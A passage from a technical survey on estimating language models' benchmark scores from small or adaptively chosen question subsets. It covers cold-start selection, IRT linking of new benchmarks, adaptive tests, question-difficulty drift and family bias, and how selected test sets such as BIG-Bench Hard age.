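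This replay selects the known scores at random, so it tests the predictor rather than a chosen set of benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose a set of five benchmarks, which gave a median error of 3.93 points, but they measured that error on the same scores they used to choose the set. They advise choosing the set again whenever the table of scores changes.

They also compared old and recent source models. They divided the 84 models into thirds by release date and used three known scores from each model in the newest third to predict its other scores. Errors were smaller when the source models came from the middle third than when they came from the oldest (p = 0.002). Both pools had 28 models, so pool size doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that older models often have scores on different benchmarks from new ones.

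Errors were also smaller when the pool contained a model that scored similarly to the target. Removing every model whose scores correlated with the target's at 0.95 or more increased errors, but removing all models by the target's developer had no clear effect.

### Why replays look kinder than tests on much stronger models

Zhang and colleagues found a gap of 13.6 points for regression on much stronger models, while the best methods in the MMLU replay were off by little more than 1 point. The two tests differ in their methods, number of questions and target models. Every target in a leaderboard replay is new, but most are ordinary releases, so the replay mainly tests interpolation. A mix of weak and strong models is also easier to rank, which probably explains why random sampling ranked the newest tenth of the MMLU models more accurately than it ranked the strongest 30%.

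A replay can be just as harsh when ability rises quickly between the source models and the targets. The clearest case is the Epoch replay with the January 2025 cutoff, where all the methods failed once Smola had corrected for the shared shift. Elapsed time alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because six months of variants on one leaderboard may bring less change than a single release by a leading developer.

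An average can also hide large errors on the models that matter most. If four of 36 targets beat every source model and their estimates were off by 8 points, while the other 32 were off by 0.4, the average gap would be 1.24 points, about the same as in the MMLU replay. The 27 targets of Zeng and Papailiopoulos are better in this respect because they are mostly prominent releases, but there are few of them, and the reported error is a median, which a few large misses hardly affect. The Open LLM Leaderboard replay had 1,888 targets, which makes its average precise but does not make the targets more demanding.

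The replays provide less evidence about recent models than their number suggests. The MMLU replay almost certainly ended before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 27 targets of Zeng and Papailiopoulos come from the period when such models became common, and the newest third includes 2026 releases such as GPT-5.5. Across their whole table, reasoning models were easier to predict than others, perhaps because they made up 51 of the 84 models. Smola's last Epoch cutoff has 83 models from 2026, for which facility location did little better than random choice and explained variance did much better. The last two studies predict scores on whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether 100 questions chosen in early 2024 would still work for a model released in 2026.

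## Whether a subset carries over to new datasets, subjects and languages

The replays in order of release kept the same questions as the models changed. Benchmarks change too, and the evidence needed depends on what changes. Maintainers may add new questions to a benchmark, so that the old subset no longer represents the whole, or add an entire benchmark to a suite. Or a tester may have a subset of mathematics and science questions and want to know how a new model will do in law.

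There is some evidence for each of these cases, but most of it comes from tests where older models had already answered the "new" questions and only the target model had not. There is much less evidence for questions that are new to every model.

### Questions that no model has answered

Methods that rely on past results can't select new questions, a limitation researchers call the cold-start problem. This can cause large errors even if the old questions are as informative as before. Suppose a quarter of an enlarged benchmark is new, and a model scores 80% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones. Its full score is 72.5%, but a subset of only old questions gives about 80%, whatever its size.

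The simplest remedy is to draw random questions from the new part in proportion to its share. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, tried to do better with two neural networks. One predicts the target model's results on the remaining questions from its results so far and the text of every question, which an embedding model converts to a list of numbers. The other picks the next question to run. It learns by trial and error on older models' results, receiving a reward whenever a question reduces the prediction error.

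Both networks work from text, so they can also handle questions without past results. To improve the predictions for such questions, Li and colleagues use the first network to guess how the older models would have answered them. They then add the guesses with low estimated uncertainty to that network's training data. A wrong guess can also have low estimated uncertainty, in which case the network trains on the error.

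They tested this on MMLU by hiding all results for 15 of its 57 subjects during training, then estimating scores over all 57. Clustering on past results or IRT values did badly because it never selected questions from the hidden subjects. Clustering on text did better, and the learned selection did best, though it was less accurate than when trained on results for all 57 subjects. With those full results, 100 selected questions gave an average error of 1.3 points. The prediction network still mattered more than the choice of questions. The plain average of 100 random questions was off by 4.2 points, and applying the network to random questions reduced the error to 1.8.

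MMLU is an easy test of cold start because the hidden subjects have the same multiple-choice format as the others. In Smola's experiments, scores on five MMLU subjects explained about 90% of the variation in scores on the rest. Scores on a batch of new programming tasks would probably be much harder to predict from the same history.

### Choosing questions by their content

*Scales++*, which needs no past results, works as follows:

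1. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences.
2. An algorithm compresses the 16 ratings into three numbers, clusters the questions by them, and keeps the question nearest each cluster's center.
3. The target model answers these questions. Their average, weighted by cluster size, gives one estimate of the full score.
4. For each demand, a regression on the target model's own answers estimates how its chance of success falls as the demand rises. The average of the 16 regressions predicts its results on the remaining questions.
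5. The final estimate blends the two, with more weight on the cluster average if the regressions seem biased.

The researchers tried this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks with 28,659 questions, using the 95 newest of 395 models as targets. They also tried it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions. No public question-level results existed for that exam, so they ran six models on all of its questions, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the average estimation gap in points.

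| Benchmark | Subset | Random | gp-IRT | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.25% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.5% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.5% | 6.6 | – | 5.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1% | 5.3 | – | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 3.2 | – | 2.9 |

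The gains were clearest at 0.25% of the leaderboard, or about 71 questions, and at 1% of Humanity's Last Exam. At 2% of the exam, the 0.3-point lead was within the margin of error. The cluster average alone had a gap of 3.4 points at that size, so the choice of questions had no measurable effect and any gain came from the regressions. Results on the leaderboard's individual benchmarks were mixed, and random sampling was sometimes best.

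The published subset of Humanity's Last Exam, tinyHLE, contains the questions that predicted best at each size. Choosing them required the six models' results, so tinyHLE isn't a pure cold-start selection. The 2.9 points are an average over ten runs of the method and don't measure how well tinyHLE works for a seventh model.

*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) selects questions by their text instead of by ratings. An embedding model converts each question and its answer, test code or other marking information into a list of numbers. The facility-location objective, described earlier for choosing whole benchmarks, then picks questions so that every other question in the same benchmark has a similar one in the subset. The researchers applied this to 61,498 questions from 35 recent benchmarks, with results from 18 models. The method still uses some past results, because they used 12 of the models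 to set how many similarities to keep per question. They tested it on the other six.

The errors here are relative, so estimating a score of 50% as 55% counts as a 10% error. With 80 selected questions, the error in the overall score was 5.0%, compared with 8.4% for random questions. For separate capabilities such as coding or mathematics, the error was 14.1%, compared with 21.3%. The overall error is smaller because overestimates in one capability cancel underestimates in another. Using IRT similarities instead of text similarities gave an overall error of 14.1%, but IRT was fitted on only 12 models, so this is weak evidence about how it would perform with a long history of model results.

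Random sampling is a weak baseline in this experiment. MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain at least 39% of the questions, so they take about 31 or more of 80 random draws and leave fewer than 50 for the other 33 benchmarks, even though the overall score weights every benchmark equally. A random draw with a fixed quota for each benchmark would have been a fairer comparison, but the main results don't include one. Text similarity still seems to help, because the method also clearly beat random sampling when it could match questions freely across benchmarks.

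Within a single benchmark, text similarity has been much less useful. Li and colleagues found that clustering on text was no better than random sampling when all questions had past results. *EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four benchmarks with 100 questions each, and they differed by at most 0.007 in both Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. This is probably because a question's text mostly reveals its subject, while scores also depend on its difficulty. When *Coresets Before Score Sets* ordered the 35 benchmarks by text alone, MMLU came first and MMLU-Pro 25th because they cover the same subjects, even though a strong model may score much higher on one than the other.

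### Where the dependence on old models goes

Selecting questions by content has one advantage over selecting them by past results. In the earlier example, rating each question's demands would separate recall questions from multi-step ones, which the old models' results could not do. But this works only for distinctions the rubric includes. If the rubric gives all puzzles the same ratings and a new model is unusually good at one type, the subset can misrepresent that model as badly as one chosen by past results.

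Scales++ and EffiEval also use other models to select questions. Scales++ relies on GPT-4o to judge what each question demands, including questions that GPT-4o can't answer. EffiEval relies on the internal activity of a single "indicator" model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, and picks questions that together activate as many different neurons in it as possible. On GSM8K, 100 questions chosen this way ranked 17 models with a Spearman's rho of 0.992, compared with 0.953 for random questions, but gave scores further from the full-benchmark scores (4.1 points against 2.9). On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama's safety restrictions interfered, so Wang and colleagues had to switch to a Qwen model.

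A method can also depend on older models' results through its predictor. Active Evaluation Acquisition can select a question that no model has answered, but the network that predicts the full score was trained on older models' answers. If a new model is strong where those models were weak, the network can make the errors described for fitted predictors. Scales++ is less exposed because it fits its regressions to the target model's own answers. Its leaderboard test held out the newest models, not the strongest, so it doesn't show how much this protects the estimate after a large jump in ability.

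### Adding a benchmark to an existing suite

When a suite gains a new benchmark, a tester may want to compare models tested before the change with those tested after it. IRT offers a common scale for this, but the scale has no natural zero. In the one-parameter version, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all predictions the same. Refitting the whole suite can therefore move a model's ability from 1.2 to 0.7 even though its answers haven't changed.

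Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, prevent this with fixed-parameter calibration, a standard technique in educational testing:

1. Fit IRT to the first benchmark using the results of a set of reference models.
2. Cluster its questions, keep one question per cluster as an anchor, and freeze the anchors' IRT values.
3. When a new benchmark arrives, run reference models on it and fit its questions' values without changing the frozen ones. Then choose and freeze anchors for the new benchmark too.
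4. Test each new model on all the anchors so far, estimate its abilities, and predict its score on every benchmark.

The frozen anchors work like a few questions shared by two editions of a school exam. If a reference model's abilities are known from the old anchors, its failures on the new benchmark show how hard the new questions are on the old scale, so nobody has to rerun the models tested before the change.

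Habba and colleagues tried this with 395 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and with 428 models on MMLU, treating each of the 57 subjects as a separate dataset. With 100 anchors per dataset, the average error was 2 to 3 points, and it didn't build up as they added datasets. On the leaderboard, 100 anchors ranked the models only slightly better than random questions did, with a rho of 0.94 compared with 0.91. On MMLU, random questions ranked the models as well as the anchors or slightly better when there were 25 or more per subject. Some MMLU subjects have only 100 questions, so 100 anchors include every question in them, and part of the agreement at that size is automatic.

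This method doesn't solve cold start, since reference models must first answer the new benchmark. On the leaderboard, errors were unstable with 25 reference models, and the method became reliable only with about 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough. The experiments added datasets in random order, all from the same period, and one pool of models answered everything. They show that the linking works when the same models have answered both the old and the new benchmark, but they didn't test whether it works when a 2026 benchmark joins a scale built on 2023 models.

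Anchors also have to be of suitable difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which places new questions on a scale in a similar way, warns that if a model's ability is outside the range of the original panel, there may be few anchors near its level, making its ability hard to estimate. To address this, the paper generates new questions near the model's level and places them on the same scale.

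### A subject that the subset never covered

In both cases above, the target model answers at least a few of the new questions. It is riskier to judge a model in a subject where it has answered none.

In an early attempt, *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) trained an "assessor", a classifier that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly from the question's text and the model's results on a small set of reference questions. Once trained, it can make predictions for questions that no model has answered and that have no answer key. They used results from 30 models on HELM-Lite and from OpenAI's models up to early 2024 on 22 reasoning datasets.

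On new questions of the same kinds as the training questions, the assessor did about as well as one trained on far more of the target model's own answers. Randomly chosen reference questions worked as well as carefully selected ones. On different kinds of questions, predictions became clearly worse for all the assessors, including those with plenty of answers from the target model, so the small reference set can't be the only cause.

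Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, got more encouraging results for whole tasks. They ran 65 models on 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks and fitted a version of IRT with one general ability and three narrower ones. In each of 20 splits, they used 55 models as sources and 10 as targets. The method chose questions for each target one at a time and used the answers to estimate the target's scores on 112 tasks it had never been run on. After 16 questions, the average error was below 7 points.

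After 128 questions, the error was still about 5 to 6 points, whereas making an ordinary random sample eight times as large would cut its error by almost two thirds. Some of the remaining error was noise in the true scores, which came from 128 questions per task. For a model scoring 60%, that noise alone could produce an average error of up to 3.5 points. The rest presumably reflects strengths and weaknesses that don't show up on other tasks. For the same number of questions, drawing from more tasks improved the estimates.

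The source models had run all 112 tasks, so the method could use their results to estimate how hard each question was and which abilities it required. This supports using a subset with no law questions to estimate a model's law score, provided that many older models have taken both the subset and the law test. There is no such evidence for a subject in which no model has been tested, so an estimate there assumes that the subject needs the same abilities as the subset. The target models were also selected at random, and the main analysis left out reasoning models.

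A benchmark's name is a poor guide to those abilities. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, which infers them from results. It fits IRT with several abilities to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning and ten test safety. The method doesn't use these labels, but it found two main abilities that matched them, and found them again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

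Some benchmarks belonged with the other group. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, depended much more on reasoning than on safety, perhaps because its questions require keeping track of who did what. Other benchmarks combined questions that measure different things. In WildJailbreak, the harmful requests were associated with safety, but the harmless ones, which test whether a model refuses too often, were associated with reasoning. In HarmBench, requests for copyrighted text had much less to do with safety than the other harmful requests did. A small HarmBench subset with too many copyright requests would therefore poorly predict how a model handles other harmful requests, such as those for phishing emails.

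The number of abilities also depends on the benchmarks and models in the analysis. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, fitted IRT to eight safety benchmarks and found three abilities within safety alone: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Together these explained 77% of the variation between models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that a single ability was not enough even for HarmBench alone, and warned that the structure it found may hold only for the models it tested. A map of abilities like BenchMIRT's can show a tester that a subset and a new subject have little in common, but it can't guarantee that two subjects grouped together for today's models will stay together for later ones.

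### Languages and weak spots

In *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well subsets of eight multilingual benchmarks preserve the pattern of a model's strengths and weaknesses, which they call diagnostic fidelity. They divided each benchmark's questions into up to 35 capability groups, pooled across languages. They then tested whether a subset puts a model's groups in the right order from strongest to weakest, and whether it finds the model's three weakest groups.

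Their own method, DiagAnchor, gives every capability group at least one question if the budget allows, and divides the rest so that small groups get more than their proportional share. Within each group, it clusters questions by the source models' results. To predict the target's result on an unanswered question, it takes the source models' average result, giving more weight to models whose results best match the target's. It then adds the difference between the target's result and the source average on the most similar question in the subset. If the source average is 0.5 for the unanswered question and 0.6 for the similar one, and the target got the similar one right, the estimate is 0.5 + (1 − 0.6), or 0.9.

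The table shows results for subsets of 10%, averaged over benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also regrouped the same predictions by language, without changing the choice of questions, to see whether they could identify each model's three weakest languages from the subsets.

| Method | Gap in overall score | Rho between models | Weakest capabilities found | Weakest languages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
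| Random | 1.3 | 0.94 | 41% | 52% |
| Random within capability groups | 1.6 | 0.93 | 57% | 49% |
| Anchor Points | 1.9 | 0.93 | 63% | 63% |
| gp-IRT, clustering on results | 1.3 | 0.96 | 63% | 61% |
| DiagAnchor | 1.7 | 0.94 | 72% | 64% |

A subset that estimates overall scores well can still be wrong about individual languages. Random sampling estimated the overall score to within 1.3 points and ranked the models well, but missed almost half of their weakest languages. Even DiagAnchor missed about one in three. Balancing the subset by capability didn't help, since random sampling within capability groups found slightly fewer weak languages than plain random sampling. A tester who cares about individual languages should probably set a quota for each one.

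Missing one of a model's weakest languages isn't always a serious error, because the measure ignores how much weaker those languages are. If a model scores 61% in one language and 62% in another, ranking them in the wrong order matters little. The full benchmarks' scores for individual languages are also noisy. One benchmark has 895 questions in 19 languages, or about 47 per language, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for a model scoring near 50%.

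Finding more weak spots also makes the overall score less accurate. With a 5% subset, DiagAnchor found 70% of the weakest capability groups when it gave all groups equal weight in dividing up the questions, compared with 62% when it weighted them by size. But the gap in the overall score rose from 1.9 to 2.2 points.

To test newer models, Liu and colleagues held out the ten most recent model configurations and used 25 to 27 earlier ones as sources, leaving out close relatives of the targets. With a 10% subset chosen by DiagAnchor, the correlation between true and estimated capability profiles was 0.87, compared with 0.90 on random splits and 0.78 for the best competing method. DiagAnchor's lead in finding the weakest capabilities shrank from 9.0 percentage points to 4.8. With a 1% subset, it found fewer of them than the best competing method. Ten configurations are a small sample, and the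 test compared capabilities, not languages.

The source models had answered questions in every language of these benchmarks, so the study gives no evidence about languages that maintainers add later. The closest test of that case is Li and colleagues' experiment with hidden MMLU subjects, which were all in English.

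## Adaptive tests and whether question difficulty stays the same for newer models

A fixed subset of questions can become too easy as models improve. An adaptive test avoids this by choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers, as some computer-based school exams do. It still depends on older models, because the tester estimates each question's difficulty from their results.

### How an adaptive test works

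The tester first fits IRT to the source models' results, which gives every question a difficulty. Testing a new model then takes four steps:

1. Start with a guess at the model's ability, usually the source models' average.
2. Run the model on the unused question that is most informative at that ability. In the one-parameter version of IRT, this is the question whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
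3. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the standard error falls below a chosen limit or the budget runs out.

Suppose the source models' abilities average 0 with a standard deviation of 2 logits. The estimate combines this information with the new model's answers, so that one right answer doesn't push it to infinity. The first three questions might go like this:

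| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Right | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | Right | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | Wrong | 1.2 |

The fourth question would have a difficulty of about 1.2. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, which gives 1.24 logits after three answers. Each well-matched question adds at most 0.25 to the total information, so a test that stops at a standard error of 0.3 needs about 45 questions.

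An adaptive test soon gives a much stronger model harder questions. Four right answers in a row would raise the model's ability estimate to about 3, and the next question would have a difficulty near 3. The test therefore measures a strong model more precisely than a fixed set of easy questions would.

### Tests during training

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to follow models during training. They fitted IRT separately to six benchmarks, using results from 102 models on a public leaderboard. Their version gives each question a discrimination as well as a difficulty. They then tested six other models, using copies saved at 61 to 94 points in each model's training.

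The study used two measures, and lower is better for both. Rank distance is the gap between a model's ranks on two benchmarks of the same skill, such as two tests of common sense. Variation is how much the results jump between successive copies of a model, relative to the model's overall improvement.

| Questions and scoring | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 100 questions | Variation, 10 questions | Variation, 100 questions |
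|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random, IRT ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 questions, most of the improvement in rank distance came from scoring random questions with IRT, while most of the reduction in variation came from adaptive selection. Adaptive sets also contained far fewer mislabeled questions, with an average of 0.01 compared with 0.75 in a set of 100 random MMLU questions. Strong models are often marked wrong on mislabeled questions, so these questions tend to have low discrimination and adaptive selection rarely picks them.

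Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once it reached a fixed precision. To reach it, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag questions early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

None of this measures the estimation gap, and probably few of the tested copies were better than all 102 source models. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge a serious problem with testing a model that is better than every source model. IRT gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that no source model solved, and the test of a very strong model quickly moves to those questions.

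Suppose half of these questions have a true difficulty of 4 and half have a true difficulty of 7, but all are recorded as 5.5. A model with an ability of 5.5 would solve 82% of the easier half and 18% of the harder half. A test that happened to use only the easier questions would estimate the model's ability as 7.0, and one that used only the harder questions would estimate it as 4.0. Hofmann and colleagues therefore advise refitting IRT regularly with results from new models.

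### Tests of finished models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built ATLAS, a similar system for finished models. They fitted IRT to more than 3,000 models from the same leaderboard and held out a tenth of the models for testing. Their version of IRT also allows for lucky guesses. To avoid relying on the same few questions, ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative ones. A test has 30 to 500 questions.

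The table shows the average error in the estimated full score, in percentage points, with the average number of questions in parentheses. All the methods used IRT to convert answers into scores.

| Method | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 4.9 (100) | 2.1 (100) | 2.4 (100) |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.0 (100) | 2.5 (97) | 1.9 (97) |
| metabench, main version | 5.4 (133) | 1.7 (154) | 5.0 (93) |
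| ATLAS, standard error limit 0.1 | 4.8 (70) | 2.3 (48) | 2.0 (41) |
| ATLAS, standard error limit 0.3 | 5.0 (32) | 2.3 (30) | 2.1 (30) |

ATLAS used fewer questions but didn't make the scores much more accurate. On HellaSwag, 30 adaptive questions gave an error of 2.1 points, while a plain average of 30 random questions would be off by about 5.8 points for a model that scores 80%. But on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, every method in the table had a larger error than a plain average of 100 random questions should have, which is at most about 4 points for any model. Converting ability to score probably adds error there.

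The standard errors used to stop the test can also be too small. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08 in the estimated ability. The actual average difference from the ability estimated with all the questions was 0.064 on TruthfulQA, but 0.157 on HellaSwag and 0.155 on WinoGrande. The standard error accounts only for chance variation in the answers and assumes that the IRT formula and the recorded question values are correct.

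Ranking models by estimated ability can also give a different order from ranking them by full score. Two models scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, but one had an estimated ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first solved more of the hard questions. When Li, Tang and colleagues ranked models by ability instead of score, between 23% and 31% of them moved by more than ten places. Ten places is a small shift among more than 3,000 models, but it matters to someone who wants the order on the full benchmark.

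### Stanford's HELM and the difficulty of new questions

Stanford's benchmark collection, HELM, includes an adaptive test that Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. The test uses the one-parameter version of IRT, also called the Rasch model. Its difficulty values for more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets come from the results of 183 models. In an earlier version of the study, with 172 models, testing with IRT roughly halved the number of questions needed on average.

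To check the fit, Truong and colleagues hid some of the results and predicted them from the rest. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The hidden results came from models and questions that also appeared in the visible data, so this check doesn't show how well the difficulties suit a new model. Truong and colleagues also tried the adaptive test on one held-out model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a dataset of online comments. Over the first 200 questions, the adaptive test estimated the model's ability clearly more accurately than random questions did, but one model on one dataset is very little evidence about future models.

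Adding questions to an adaptive test normally requires running many models on them first to estimate their difficulty. Truong and colleagues instead trained a predictor that estimates a question's difficulty from its text and the dataset it belongs to. They report that predicted difficulties worked about as well as those fitted to models' answers. They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, which could be used when an adaptive test runs out of suitable ones.

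Predicting difficulty was much harder within a single subject. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT to 35 models' answers to 2,000 difficult mathematics questions and tried to predict the questions' difficulties from their text. The typical error was more than 1 logit, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 73%. When the task was only to pick the harder of two questions, the best predictor scored 72% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Difficulty may have been easier to predict in HELM because its 22 datasets differ in difficulty, so knowing which dataset a question comes from already helps a lot.

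### Choosing questions from similar models

Adaptive tests usually adjust to how able a model is, but two equally able models can have different strengths. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, developed a method called TailoredBench that looks for source models resembling the target:

1. Cluster the questions by all the source models' results, and pick ten as a probe.
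2. Run the target model on the probe, and find the source models whose results match its own most closely.
3. Cluster the questions again using only those source models. Keep the ten probe questions and add others, for a total of 20 to 40.
4. Run the target on the added questions, and use the matching models' averages to predict its results on the rest.

In step 4, if the target's result on a selected question is *c*, and the matching models average *s* on that question and *s′* on another in the same cluster, the prediction for the other question is

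$$\frac{(c+0.5)(s'+0.5)}{s+0.5}-0.5$$

If the target was right, and the matching models average 0.8 on the selected question and 0.6 on the other, the prediction is 0.77.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks, each with results from 99 to 153 models. With 20 HellaSwag questions, the estimation gap was 2.0 points, compared with 6.0 for the best of random sampling, Anchor Points and gp-IRT. With 20 GSM8K questions, it was 3.5 points, compared with 5.5. Across all benchmarks and subset sizes, the gap was 31.4% smaller than the best alternative's. The advantage shrank with more questions, and gp-IRT did equally well on HellaSwag with 150 questions.

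Yuan and colleagues argue that a single fixed subset represents the benchmark poorly for target models. They clustered HellaSwag questions by the source models' results and measured how far questions were from the center of their cluster. The average distance was 10.09 with the source models' results and 12.48 with the target models' results. But clusters fit the data that produced them better than new data, so some increase would appear even if the two groups of models were alike. The groups were also split at random, so the increase isn't evidence about whether a subset gets worse with time. TailoredBench's smaller errors are better evidence for choosing questions separately for each model.

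Target models mostly matched with source models from their own family. The first model of a new family has no source models from its own family to match with, and ten answers give little evidence for choosing the best match from another family.

### What happens when difficulty changes

Fluid Benchmarking, ATLAS and HELM all treat a question's difficulty as fixed once they have estimated it. So does the linking method of Habba and colleagues, which uses frozen question values to connect new datasets to an old scale. All four assume that two questions that were equally hard for old models are also equally hard for new ones. If every question became 1 logit easier for new models, the results would look the same as if those models were 1 logit more able, which is harmless. Changes in difficulty cause problems when they are larger for some questions than for others.

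Suppose an adaptive test gives a new model 50 questions with a recorded difficulty of 1.5, but half of them have become 2 logits easier for new models. If the model's ability is 1.5, judged by the unchanged questions, it would solve 50% of those and 88% of the others, or 69% overall. The test would estimate its ability at 2.3, with a standard error of about 0.3. Adding more questions of the same kind would reduce the standard error but not the 0.8-logit overestimate.

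A plain average of random questions avoids this problem, as does the adaptive method of Wu and colleagues, which corrects for the questions it leaves out. ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking don't make this correction.

In educational testing, a change in a question's difficulty or discrimination over time is called item parameter drift. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. For example, a question shows DIF if two equally able models from different families have a 70% and a 45% chance of solving it. The guide *Item parameter drift* notes that some specialists treat drift as a special case of DIF, but warns against confusing them. A question that becomes easier for all families at once shows drift but no DIF between families, while a question that favors one family by the same amount every year shows DIF but no drift.

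School testing programs routinely check for drift in question difficulty. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (2021) describes one such check on a test that tracks students' progress, where a shift in the scale could be mistaken for learning. AI benchmarks can also drift because developers may train new models on some of the questions, intentionally or not.

### Evidence from later models and other families

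Li, Tang and colleagues tested ATLAS on later models using ARC, a set of science questions. They fitted the question values on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126 for the later models, compared with 0.084 for a random split. The error in the full score was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the random split. Drift in question difficulty would produce these larger errors, but later models may also have been harder to measure for other reasons. The leaderboard closed in June 2024, so the later models probably span only about two months.

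They also held out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, which has an unusual design. The error in the full score again rose to 4.4 points, but the error in the ability estimates barely changed, at 0.091. On average, the recorded difficulties fit the new family fairly well.

An average like this can hide changes in the order of closely matched models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, September 2026) studied DIF between the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Zheng and Yang estimated each model's abilities without using its family, then measured how much better or worse each family did on each question than those abilities predicted. They kept the half of the questions that depended least on family, and weighted them to preserve the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty. To avoid circular results, they chose the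 questions using models from half the uploaders and scored models from the rest.

The overall ranking of the models hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.90 on every benchmark. But many pairs of models from different families that had scored within 1 point of each other swapped places. The table compares this with random halves that had the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed, least family-dependent half | Pairs reversed, random half |
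|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the original order of a near-tied pair predicted the new order barely better than chance. Questions that favored a family in one half of the uploaders tended to favor it in the other half too, so the family effects weren't just noise. No family gained on every benchmark, and Zheng and Yang found no type of content that explained the effects.

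Not all of the reversals come from family differences. On the four benchmarks where the effect appeared, near-tied models from the same family also changed places about 10 percentage points more often than with random halves. With another method of estimating abilities, the excess for different families fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. A family may also be truly better at a skill that the estimated abilities miss, and removing those questions would then make the test less fair. Zheng and Yang therefore don't claim that the new order is more correct than the old one. But their results suggest that an adaptive test, which gives each model different questions, needs a margin of more than a point to rank models from different families.

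### Why adding a few models is a weak test

Li, Xu and colleagues checked whether the question difficulties in RIDE were stable by adding five models to the original 35 and refitting the IRT model. The old and new difficulties had a Kendall's tau of 0.995. They concluded that the estimates were robust to new data.

However, the original 35 models still dominate the refit. If 21 of them solved a question and all five new models failed it, its solve rate would fall only from 60% to 52.5%. Even if the new models' solve rates were uncorrelated with the old models' and varied as much across questions, the correlation between the old and combined solve rates would be 35/√(35² + 5²), or about 0.99.

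RIDE originally fitted its difficulties to the results of 35 real models and 400 simulated ones generated from those results. The refit with five new models probably included the simulated models too, because adding five models to 35 would normally change the order of difficulties by chance more than a tau of 0.995 allows. If so, the new models made up about 1% of the data, and tau would be about 0.99 even if their results were unrelated to the old difficulties.

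The choice of models made the check even easier to pass. Two of the five were weaker than the average of the original 35, and the others included small models such as GPT-4.1 nano. A real test of drift would estimate question difficulties from new models alone and compare them with the old ones. Five models are too few for that, because each question could have only six solve rates.

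## What happened to selected test sets in long use

Some public test sets have stayed in use for years after someone selected them from a larger collection, much longer than most of the replays covered. Four things can make such a set less informative:

- Selection on old models: the selectors chose questions by how earlier models answered, and later models answer differently.
- Saturation: the best models all score about the same, usually near the top.
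- Leaked answers: models saw the questions or their solutions during training.
- Faulty questions: the answer key is wrong, or the marking rejects correct solutions.

Most histories show that a set aged without isolating the cause, because several of these usually happened at once.

### BIG-Bench Hard

In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of the more than 200 language tasks in BIG-Bench to form BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they first dropped tasks that were too small, had too many subtasks, lacked human scores or were hard to score. They then dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater.

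This rule makes later progress look larger than it would on the whole collection. Suppose the old models averaged 60% on all the tasks but 40% on the hard ones, and new models average 92% on both. The gain is then 52 points on the hard tasks, compared with 32 on the whole collection.

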